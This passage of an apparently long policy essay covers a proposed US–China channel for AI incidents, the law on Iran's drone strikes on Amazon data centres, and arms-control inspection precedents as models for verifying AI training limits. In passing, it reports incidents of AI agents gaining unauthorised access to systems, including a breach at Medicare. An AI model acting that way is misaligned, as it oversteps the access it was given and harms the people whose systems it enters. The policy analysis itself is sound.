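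Neither statement explained how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, a breach like the one at Medicare would go unreported. A low threshold would produce many reports, but would also give officials practice handling them before a crisis.

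The talks in November produced little more detail. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the channel would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models, but he did not say when it would open or how alerts would work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The next day he promised "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called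 for more communication about AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

Bessent later said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Such an agreement would not cover a company's test that goes wrong, because no military decision is involved. As far as public reports show, the governments left Shenzhen without defining an incident or opening the channel.

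Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary written before the Shenzhen meeting, that even a working channel would lack information to carry because developers in both countries do not currently supply it. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to report to regulators either. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

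Lee and Hedlin find a different weakness in China. The government has wide powers over its companies, but it divides those powers among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the best specialists work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records. Lee and Hedlin want the United States to adopt binding rules on testing, with auditors whom the companies neither choose nor pay. They want China to combine its legal authority with its technical expertise.

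They are right that the channel depends on domestic law, and the American half of their argument is hard to rebut. California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical incidents, normally within 15 days, but it defines them mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that only opened some files would probably not qualify. Fifteen days is also far too slow for a crisis. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the accord's signatories agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors and announce controls against models accessing systems "in unexpected ways" by the end of the year. The published commitments set no deadline for telling the government when those controls fail. A reporting law would not be enough either, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed, and in the Medicare case most of the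 delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The obvious model for the incident channel is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken about half a day to reach Washington. The hotline used teletype because written messages left less room for misunderstanding than a telephone call. Carrying messages within minutes was enough, because the leaders at each end already knew or could quickly learn what their own forces were doing.

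President Johnson used the hotline in this way during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft to help. Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going only to investigate. He could say this with confidence because he commanded them and could have recalled them if Kosygin had objected.

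In the Chinese example, the president would have to find the right company before he could explain anything, and then rely on it to stop the agent. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, who sees no clear way for either government to convince the other that an intrusion like this was an accident. A president can use a hotline to give an assurance quickly, but the assurance is only as reliable as his knowledge of what the company is doing.

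A lesser-known agreement from 1971 is a closer model for the incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They could make that promise because officers guarded every warhead and had to report anything that happened to it. For AI, Congress would have to require developers to report incidents in a similar way, and the government would need staff on call who could reach each company's engineers at night.

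China has also ignored existing hotlines. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In 2026 Beijing may not be sure whom to call. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that China sees an internal fight in Washington and that "they don't really know who they can talk to".

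## Are privately owned data centres lawful targets, and who protects them?

A company's data centres may be attacked because of what its government does. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Soon afterwards, another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), this was probably the first time anyone had deliberately attacked data centres from the air in a war.

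### The damage and Iran's reasons

The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems did further damage, according to CBS News' *Amazon says drones hit 3 of its Middle East data centers*. AWS had planned for accidents, but not for an attack like this. It divides each region into at least three separate zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. If accidents independently put each zone out of action one day in a hundred, at least two of three zones will be down together on only about three days in 10,000. But AWS keeps the zones in a region within 100 kilometres of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), so an attacker who can reach one zone can probably reach the next. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel,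 2026) reports that the drones disabled two of the UAE's three zones.

Three large Emirati banks reported outages, as did the ride-hailing service Careem and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay. EnterpriseAM, a business news service whose own website went down, reported that several services were soon running again. It restored its site by moving to another AWS region and recovering missing data from its own computers.

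Customers who kept their only copies in the Gulf fared worse. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*), and an Iranian strike started a fire at an AWS site there on 1 April. An internal memo quoted in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) warned staff not to expect normal levels of backup in Bahrain or the UAE. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Data stored only in Bahrain could not be recovered either, and BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* adds that AWS did not expect to have more news for customers there until early 2027.

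Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said the data centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. AWS declined to comment on that claim, and nobody has shown publicly that the American military lost any computing power. Iran then widened its threats. On 11 March a news agency close to the government listed about 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. On 31 March Iran labelled 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, including Apple, Tesla and Boeing, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026).

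American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers describe the strikes as a response to the attack on Amazon. But according to SMEX, a digital rights organisation, one of the sites reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guard, so the attackers may have chosen it for its own military value.

### Applying the legal test

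The law of armed conflict lets armed forces attack military objectives but not civilian objects. It binds both sides, whoever started the war. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, use or intended use, and destroying it would offer the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but it binds them as customary law. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply the definition to the Gulf strikes in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

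The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because a data centre that stores military intelligence or runs AI for choosing targets contributes to military action. Claude, which American forces used in the war, runs on Amazon's cloud, but nobody has shown that it ran in these three buildings. American rules normally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. Exceptions are possible, and forces that need results quickly might want their computing close to the fighting. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore think that if American forces used the sites at all, they more likely ran AI there than stored data.

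The advantage from destroying a data centre must be concrete, not hypothetical. If copies of the data exist elsewhere, destroying one site still offers an advantage, but a smaller one. Past use alone does not make a site a lawful target. The Intercept asks whether Iran could lawfully attack an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana because Anthropic built Claude partly with its chips. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a law scholar, answers that it depends on how the site is being used at the time of the attack. If engineers there were then improving a model for use in military operations, it could be a lawful target.

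When in doubt, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian. Iranian media said the Guard struck "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy. Klonowska and Schmitt object that an attacker must establish that role before striking. The Intercept takes the statement to mean that Iran wanted to draw attention to the sites' role. The English is a translation, so its wording is weak evidence for either reading.

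Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt think too little information is public for a definitive judgment. They are right, but the evidence that is public favours Amazon. Too little has been published about the Tehran sites to judge those strikes either. A link to the Revolutionary Guard would not make a site a lawful target unless the Guard was using it for military action.

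A peacetime strike to stop a company from building superintelligence would also have to comply with the United Nations Charter, which forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage of such a project as self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack. Even governments that accept self-defence against an imminent attack would have to broaden the idea considerably to cover training. If the two countries were already at war, the attacker would still have to show that the model's military use was more than a possibility.

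### Shared buildings and military contracts

Many data centres are dual-use. Suppose that 200 of a building's 10,000 servers process military intelligence and the rest serve banks, shops and hospitals. Most lawyers would call the whole building a military objective. An attacker must still avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions to reduce any civilian harm. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the other 9,800 servers counts as civilian harm.

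Suppose a data centre holds 200 military servers alongside servers used by banks. The United States and Israel say an attacker need not count damage to the banks' servers, at least when nobody can hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The attacker would still have to consider the people inside and any nearby buildings. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count the civilian servers too. It would then also have to ask whether it could disable the military servers another way, for example by hacking them. On both views, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths, such as those of hospital patients whose doctors lose access to records, but not the inconvenience of being unable to reach a bank account.

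Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that bombing a shared data centre may be indiscriminate in itself because a bomb cannot hit only particular servers. Their argument is most convincing when the attacker could have used a cyberattack instead. American companies own much of the world's commercial cloud, and the American view gives their customers less protection than the Red Cross view would.

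A company's contract with a military does not make its buildings lawful targets, because the legal test is what each building does or will do. AWS alone has more than 900 data centres in over 50 countries, according to Moffet and Travers. Microsoft shares a large Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Google and Oracle, and reserves data centres in Iowa and Virginia for the Pentagon. Those sites could be lawful targets in a war with the United States. The contract would not make a Microsoft data centre in Dubai a lawful target unless the military also used it or firmly planned to. Iran's list of 18 companies therefore has no legal force, though particular Boeing factories that make military aircraft could qualify.

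In practice, an attacker can rarely find out what a data centre is being used for. Cloud companies keep their customers' work secret and may know little about it themselves, as Microsoft found with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The military renting the servers knows, but wants to keep that information from its enemy.

States must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks on their own forces. They can rent separate buildings, or at least keep military work separate from hospitals' data. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, while Israel argues that commercial clouds offer computing it could not otherwise obtain. Separation makes an attack on the military building easier to justify, which may make militaries hesitate. But it also gives an enemy a reason to leave the other buildings alone, and makes it clear when the enemy has attacked them anyway.

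### Whose attack is it?

The United States does not appear to have promised publicly before the war that it would defend American companies' data centres abroad. Its commitments in the Gulf were to countries. Under a 2023 agreement, the United States and Bahrain would consult on a response if anyone attacked Bahrain. In October 2025 President Trump declared that the United States would treat an attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to American security. The UAE had close military ties to the United States but no defence treaty with it.

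The United States has faced this problem in the Gulf before. During the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s, Kuwait registered 11 of its oil tankers in the United States so that the US Navy would protect them. On 15 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sungari*, an American-owned tanker flying the Liberian flag, and Washington did not retaliate. The next day another missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, one of the Kuwaiti tankers now flying the American flag. Washington blamed Iran, and three days later American warships shelled Iranian oil platforms. Whether the United States retaliated depended on the ship's flag rather than its owner's nationality.

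In 2003, the International Court of Justice considered the American response and found too little evidence that Iran had fired the missile at the *Sea Isle City*. It also said that an attack on another tanker, the *Texaco Caribbean*, was not in itself an attack on the United States, whoever owned the ship, because it did not fly the American flag. By the same reasoning, Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were attacks on those two countries, which could defend themselves and ask the United States for help.

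A data centre has no flag to show which state protects it, but the United States could publish a list of the sites it would defend. This would be a more specific form of Rehman's proposal to declare some AI laboratories off limits. The list would make the American commitment clearer, but an enemy might conclude that any site not on it was safe to attack.

Even a clear promise might not have protected Amazon in March 2026, because the United States was already bombing Iran. In George's formula, retaliation deters only to the extent that the attacker can avoid it by holding back. Suppose Iran would gain 10 from a strike if nobody retaliated, and the chance of retaliation is 50%. If retaliation would add 30 to the damage Iran was already suffering, its expected loss is 15 and its expected gain is 5, so it holds back. If retaliation would add only 2, the expected loss is 1 and Iran attacks. Iran's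 continued strikes after the bombing in Tehran fit this explanation, though Iran may also not have known that the bombing was meant as a reply.

American troops also could not work as a tripwire, as they had in West Germany, because the United States was already in the war and Iran was attacking the troops' bases.

### Who pays for protection and loss

Deterrence by denial depended on Emirati and Bahraini air defences, since Amazon had guards, fences and cameras but nothing to stop a drone. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, points out that destroying some of the cooling units can shut down a whole site, even if the servers aren't hit. By common estimates, an Iranian Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million. Jamming and smaller interceptors are cheaper, but any government short of defences has to choose between protecting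 data centres, airports and drinking-water plants.

Governments that defend data centres for free may encourage companies to build in dangerous places. Suppose a company could save $8 million a year by moving to a country with cheap electricity, but would expect to lose $10 million a year from attacks there, so it stays at home. If a government then spends $12 million a year on defences that halve the expected loss, the company moves, because it now saves $8 million and loses only $5 million. The government is spending $12 million a year for the company to gain $3 million. A government could avoid this by charging for protection or by making the company pay for its own reinforced buildings and backup power.

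Amazon has little prospect of making Iran pay for the damage. Abuwasel cites a 1923 ruling that the United States owed a British company nothing for telegraph cables the US Navy had cut during the Spanish–American War of 1898. The tribunal reasoned that cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war and that the company had to carry Spanish official messages. Abuwasel concludes that claims over the Gulf strikes are very unlikely to succeed. However, the precedent covers lawful attacks, and Iran's may not have been lawful. A larger difficulty is finding a court that can make Iran pay. American companies recovered more than $2 billion through a tribunal that the two governments created in 1981, but only because Washington had frozen Iranian assets and negotiated a settlement.

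Insurance may not help much, since ordinary property policies often exclude war. The argument that won Merck's case would not help Amazon, because a drone strike is plainly military action. Amazon may also bear some of its customers' losses. In 2017 Dubai's highest court held an airline charter company responsible for a flight it could not operate because the war in Yemen had closed Saudi airspace. The courts reasoned partly that a company signing a contract during a regional war should expect disruption. This reasoning applies poorly to customers who signed with AWS in calmer years, but the courts also held that the provider bears the loss when war makes a service impossible to provide. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Amazon suspended some billing in the UAE. Customers still had to cover their own losses of business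 and data.

Investors were not very worried. Amazon's shares fell 1.6 per cent in early trading after the announcement, according to CBS News, but Abuwasel reports that they later rose about 3 per cent. Analysts expected customers to buy backup services in more than one region. Amazon can therefore lose buildings in one country and earn more elsewhere, so it has less reason than the UAE to pay for air defence in that country.

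### Building far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built far from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer bystanders and be less likely to start a larger war. Distance would protect people nearby, but it would not prevent the loss of services such as banking, and lost services caused most of the reported civilian harm in the Gulf.

Companies choose data centre sites for land, cheap power, nearby customers and fast connections. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a message from Dubai to Frankfurt and back takes about a twentieth of a second even by the shortest route. That hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer, but it adds up to a serious delay for software that has to consult a database many times to complete one payment. Many governments also limit the choice of site by requiring public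 bodies and their contractors to keep sensitive data inside the country.

| Kind of computing | What ties it to a place | Could it move far from cities? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Power, land and very short links between chips | Yes, as one large site |
| Answering questions from AI users | Power and some national data rules | Mostly |
| Banking and other business software | Speed and national data rules | Some of it, within the same country |
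| Military AI near a battlefield | Speed and secure links | Only as far as the fighting allows |

The proposal thus suits the training sites that matter most to Hendrycks and colleagues. Companies already put some of these in the countryside, where they can get enough land and electricity. A remote site can also be easier to attack lawfully in wartime, because there is less likely harm to civilians to weigh against the military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues might accept this, since they want rival projects to remain exposed, but the owners and their insurers would not. People living nearby may object too. The Intercept compares them to residents of the thinly populated Upper Midwest, where the United States placed many of its nuclear missiles, partly because it expected them to draw Soviet warheads away from cities.

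The UAE is planning almost the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. It had planned to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi with American partners. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its location. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country, put some buildings underground and add missile and drone defences. They may put the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. Reuters' sources are unnamed, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

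Dispersal makes training less efficient, as Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains. During training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. If they are in different places, they spend more time waiting for those results, so the same budget buys less useful computing. A company can more easily disperse the computers that answer users' questions, because each question needs only a small group of chips.

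The Emirati plan also shows why a ban on fortified data centres would be hard to negotiate. Iran has already bombed data centres in the UAE, so the country has a reason to bury its computers that has nothing to do with superintelligence. But from outside, a bunker built against Iranian drones looks much like one built to protect an American model from Chinese sabotage. China has particular reason to be suspicious, because the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. An agreement could allow defences against drones but forbid deep bunkers, or allow bunkers only for computers that do not train frontier models. Inspectors would then need to see what the computers inside were doing, and the companies that own the computers would have to let them in.

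## How have arms inspectors worked inside private industry?

Private companies have admitted foreign arms inspectors before. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that, from 1988, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Utah plant owned by the company Hercules, which could not realistically object because it made rocket motors for the US government. Such cases were rare before 1993, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment.

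Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, inspectors also visit companies that have nothing to do with weapons. Negotiators tried to add similar visits to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but their talks collapsed in 2001.

### What chemical companies declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but it cannot ban most of the chemicals used to make them, because industry needs those chemicals. It therefore lists the most worrying ones in three schedules. It also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since many of these plants could switch to making weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors to check all of these sites. The thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 and for other plants are taken from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and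 the inspection figures from the OPCW (2025).

| Category | Example | Yearly amount that opens a plant to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients | Sarin, a nerve agent | Generally 100 grams | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with modest industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 10 kg to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 42 | 18 |
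| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a poison gas in the First World War | 200 tonnes | 10 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone, a solvent | 200 tonnes | 137 | 8 |

Companies report to the OPCW through a national authority in each member state, which collects their figures and sends them on, much as governments do for private reactors. The British authority collects figures from about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, 66 of them declared large-scale production of other organic chemicals, and nine declared work with Schedule 2 chemicals. More than 250 reported smaller amounts, which the department combines into national totals. British law requires all of them to answer the authority and to let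 inspectors in.

Of the 88 states that sent the OPCW declarations of relevant activity in 2023, 20 missed the deadline (OPCW, 2025).

### What happens on a routine inspection

Governments have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites to the OPCW. It carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, fewer than the 241 a year that Diplomat Magazine reported when the Chemical Weapons Convention had two fewer members. If inspectors chose sites at random, each site would have a 4 per cent chance of a visit in any year and a 34 per cent chance over ten years (1 − 0.96¹⁰). But they visit Schedule 1 and 2 sites much more often, so other plants can go decades without an inspection.

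An ordinary plant gets at least five days' notice, and the inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. A UK government guide (2016) prepares staff for each phase, from notification to follow-up. Inspectors hear a briefing, tour the plant and compare its equipment and records with what the government declared. Before leaving, they give the national authority their preliminary findings. The Indian authority says it receives the final report for comment within ten days and treats it as highly protected.

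The treaty also limits how often inspectors can come. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants together, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus a number equal to 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a total of 20. Under this formula, Britain's limit in 2025 was about six inspections, and it received three.

Inspectors sometimes take a sample. A full analysis could reveal a company's recipe, so the inspectors' software can run in a "blinded" mode, which compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows only the matches. Inspectors then learn little beyond whether a banned substance is present.

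These visits keep declarations accurate and make it risky to misuse a declared plant, but they are unlikely to catch a government that makes nerve gas at an undeclared site.

### The inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to search any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state cannot refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous request, but only by a three-quarters vote.

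The inspected state can, however, use managed access, which means negotiating what inspectors see to protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Staff may lock away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. If they block access to something, they must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not a violation. The state can also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, which gives a company time to prepare for the visit but also time to remove evidence of a violation.

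No government requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and the end of 2024. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use such powers when a great power backs the suspect. An accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal the source of its suspicions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

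### How chemical companies helped to write the rules

The Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections in 1987, and negotiators then had to work out how to inspect thousands of civilian chemical plants. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, find that companies pressed for limits that would protect their trade secrets. But the companies also helped draft the procedures. Safety and environmental inspectors already visited chemical plants in many countries, so the companies knew how to admit outsiders without revealing much. From 1988, governments and companies tested the proposed rules in mock inspections at working plants.

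Vaynman and Volpe add that the chemical industry's technology was mature by the 1990s and held few secrets that would have greatly helped a competitor. Companies also stood to gain from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Western firms had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme in the 1980s, and the rest of the industry wanted to distance itself from them. The treaty also restricts trade with countries that don't join. When the US Senate debated it in 1997, the main American trade association warned that rejection could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

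### The limits in American law

Congress did not pass a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention until October 1998, and routine inspections of American companies did not begin until 2000. The Constitution protects businesses from unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that even workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry.

The 1998 law therefore requires the government to ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without suspicion of wrongdoing if officials chose the site by a neutral method. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The treaty allows for constitutional limits of this kind, but probable cause could be hard to establish, because a foreign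 government's suspicion may rest on intelligence that it would not show to an American judge.

Two other provisions are harder to defend. Inspectors may not send samples to a laboratory outside the United States, and the president may refuse any inspection that he decides could threaten national security, although the treaty gives him no right to do so. No president is publicly known to have used this power, but every other government can use it as an excuse to claim the same one. Congress imposed these limits even though the industry supported the treaty, so a company's consent does not guarantee that its government will cooperate.

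### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union would have found them unacceptably intrusive, and the United States, which had already given up its biological weapons, saw little military reason for anyone to cheat. The Soviet Union then built an enormous secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian drug enterprise. The West learned about the programme from defectors.

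The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying compliance, and in 1995 its member states began negotiating a protocol to add one. The 2001 draft required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have made short visits to some declared sites and investigated suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

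Drug and biotechnology companies had good reason to worry about inspections, because a swab from a fermentation tank can pick up a microbe that a company has spent years developing, and anyone who has the microbe can grow more. Inspectors would also have learned less than they do at a chemical plant. A few cells can become a stockpile within days, so a threshold in tonnes is of little use, and a factory can sterilise its tanks before inspectors arrive. Vaynman and Volpe regard the industry's strong opposition as the main difference from the chemical negotiations. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method over concerns about proprietary information.

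But company secrets probably did not decide the outcome in 2001. The companies' lobbying had already helped to weaken the draft, which let the host government decide how much visitors to declared sites would see. That weakness made it easier for Washington to complain that the visits would catch nobody. The remaining objections had more to do with governments than with companies. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment. American officials called this work defensive and lawful, but would not have wanted to explain it to foreign visitors. Iran, China and several other countries also wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, and Washington refused.

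*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) supports a political explanation. It scores arms control agreements out of 100 on the strength of their verification, giving the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82 and START I, a 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear forces, 58.69. It attributes the Convention's low score to the conditions of the negotiation rather than the danger of the weapons. The weights behind the scores are a matter of judgement, but a treaty without inspectors would score badly under almost any weighting.

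The Bush administration would probably have rejected the protocol even if the companies had supported it. Their opposition mattered mainly because it denied the protocol the kind of business support that had helped the chemical treaty through the Senate.

### The price of being seen

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control usually fails because access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. They write that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, even though it had little left to hide, because it feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

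In their model, one state can arm secretly while another watches. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is what the first state gains by arming successfully, compared with the punishment for being caught, and k is the cost of trying. Apart from an adjustment for the value of future gains, a deal without inspections can hold if

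(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The temptation, on the right side, is then 8. If spies detect one attempt in ten (τ = 0.1), the left side is 3.8 and the deal fails. If inspectors raise τ to 0.5, the left side rises to 11 and the deal holds.

But inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. If this information is worth e to the inspecting state, that state has to keep at least e of the savings, S, or it would do better to break the deal and attack. That leaves at most S − e to reward the other side for complying. In this simplified example, the deal survives if e is 3 but fails once e exceeds about 5.5. Managed access is meant to lower e without lowering τ by as much.

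Governments have often been unable to agree on how much inspection is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

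Coe and Vaynman write about military secrets. A pesticide factory has few of these, so on their account the United States risked little by opening one to inspectors. But an inspection can also expose trade secrets. The company bears that loss, while the government and the public get most of the added security. A government may therefore accept an inspection that the company would refuse, just as it may want a security upgrade that a utility would not buy.

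### Two variables and a missing third

Vaynman and Volpe bring civilian industry into arms control theory by considering two features of a technology: how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widely used, they will see much that doesn't concern them. Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 military technologies.

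| | Narrow uses | Wide uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements that satellites could check | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of uranium and plutonium: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and later satellites: almost no agreements |

Arms control tends to fail when a weapon is hard to tell apart from a civilian tool and inspections could expose other military secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Washington feared that inspectors would learn about its most sensitive satellites.

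The theory explains the contrast between chemicals and biotechnology less well. Vaynman and Volpe give both the same scores: military use is hard to tell from civilian use, the weapons have a narrow military role, and the civilian industry is widespread. They place chemicals with uranium and biotechnology in the dead zone because they judge that commercial worries weighed more heavily for biotechnology. That is plausible, but it adds a third variable, the age of an industry's secrets, which they assessed knowing how the negotiations had ended.

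They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because a military model may look like a civilian one and both will be used almost everywhere. They suggest that governments try to restrict what others do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

### When companies have said yes

Chemical companies accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors had to determine only whether a plant was making something banned, and they could usually do so without learning how it made everything else. The companies had lived with regulators for decades, had helped test the rules, and stood to lose exports if their country stayed out of the treaty. Their competitors in almost every major economy faced the same obligations. The inspectors worked for an international body rather than a rival state, and they rarely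 visited most plants. Biotechnology companies in 2001 could also have had international inspectors and rare visits, but they had newer secrets, less experience of inspection and no comparable threat to their exports.

Neither industry chose freely. Once a government had ratified the chemical treaty and passed a law, a company could insist on a warrant or on managed access, but it could not opt out. Companies could, however, influence the treaty's content and its chances of ratification.

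Frontier AI developers look more like the biotechnology companies than the chemical ones. A model's weights resemble a valuable microbe, because a visitor who takes a copy has the whole product. No regulator has spent decades in the developers' buildings, and no treaty threatens their exports. They have admitted some outside evaluators, but on terms they negotiated and can withdraw. AI is also harder to inspect than chemicals. A test can show whether a sample contains sarin, but the same chips can train a medical model or one that breaks into power grids.

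## How could limits on AI training be verified inside companies?

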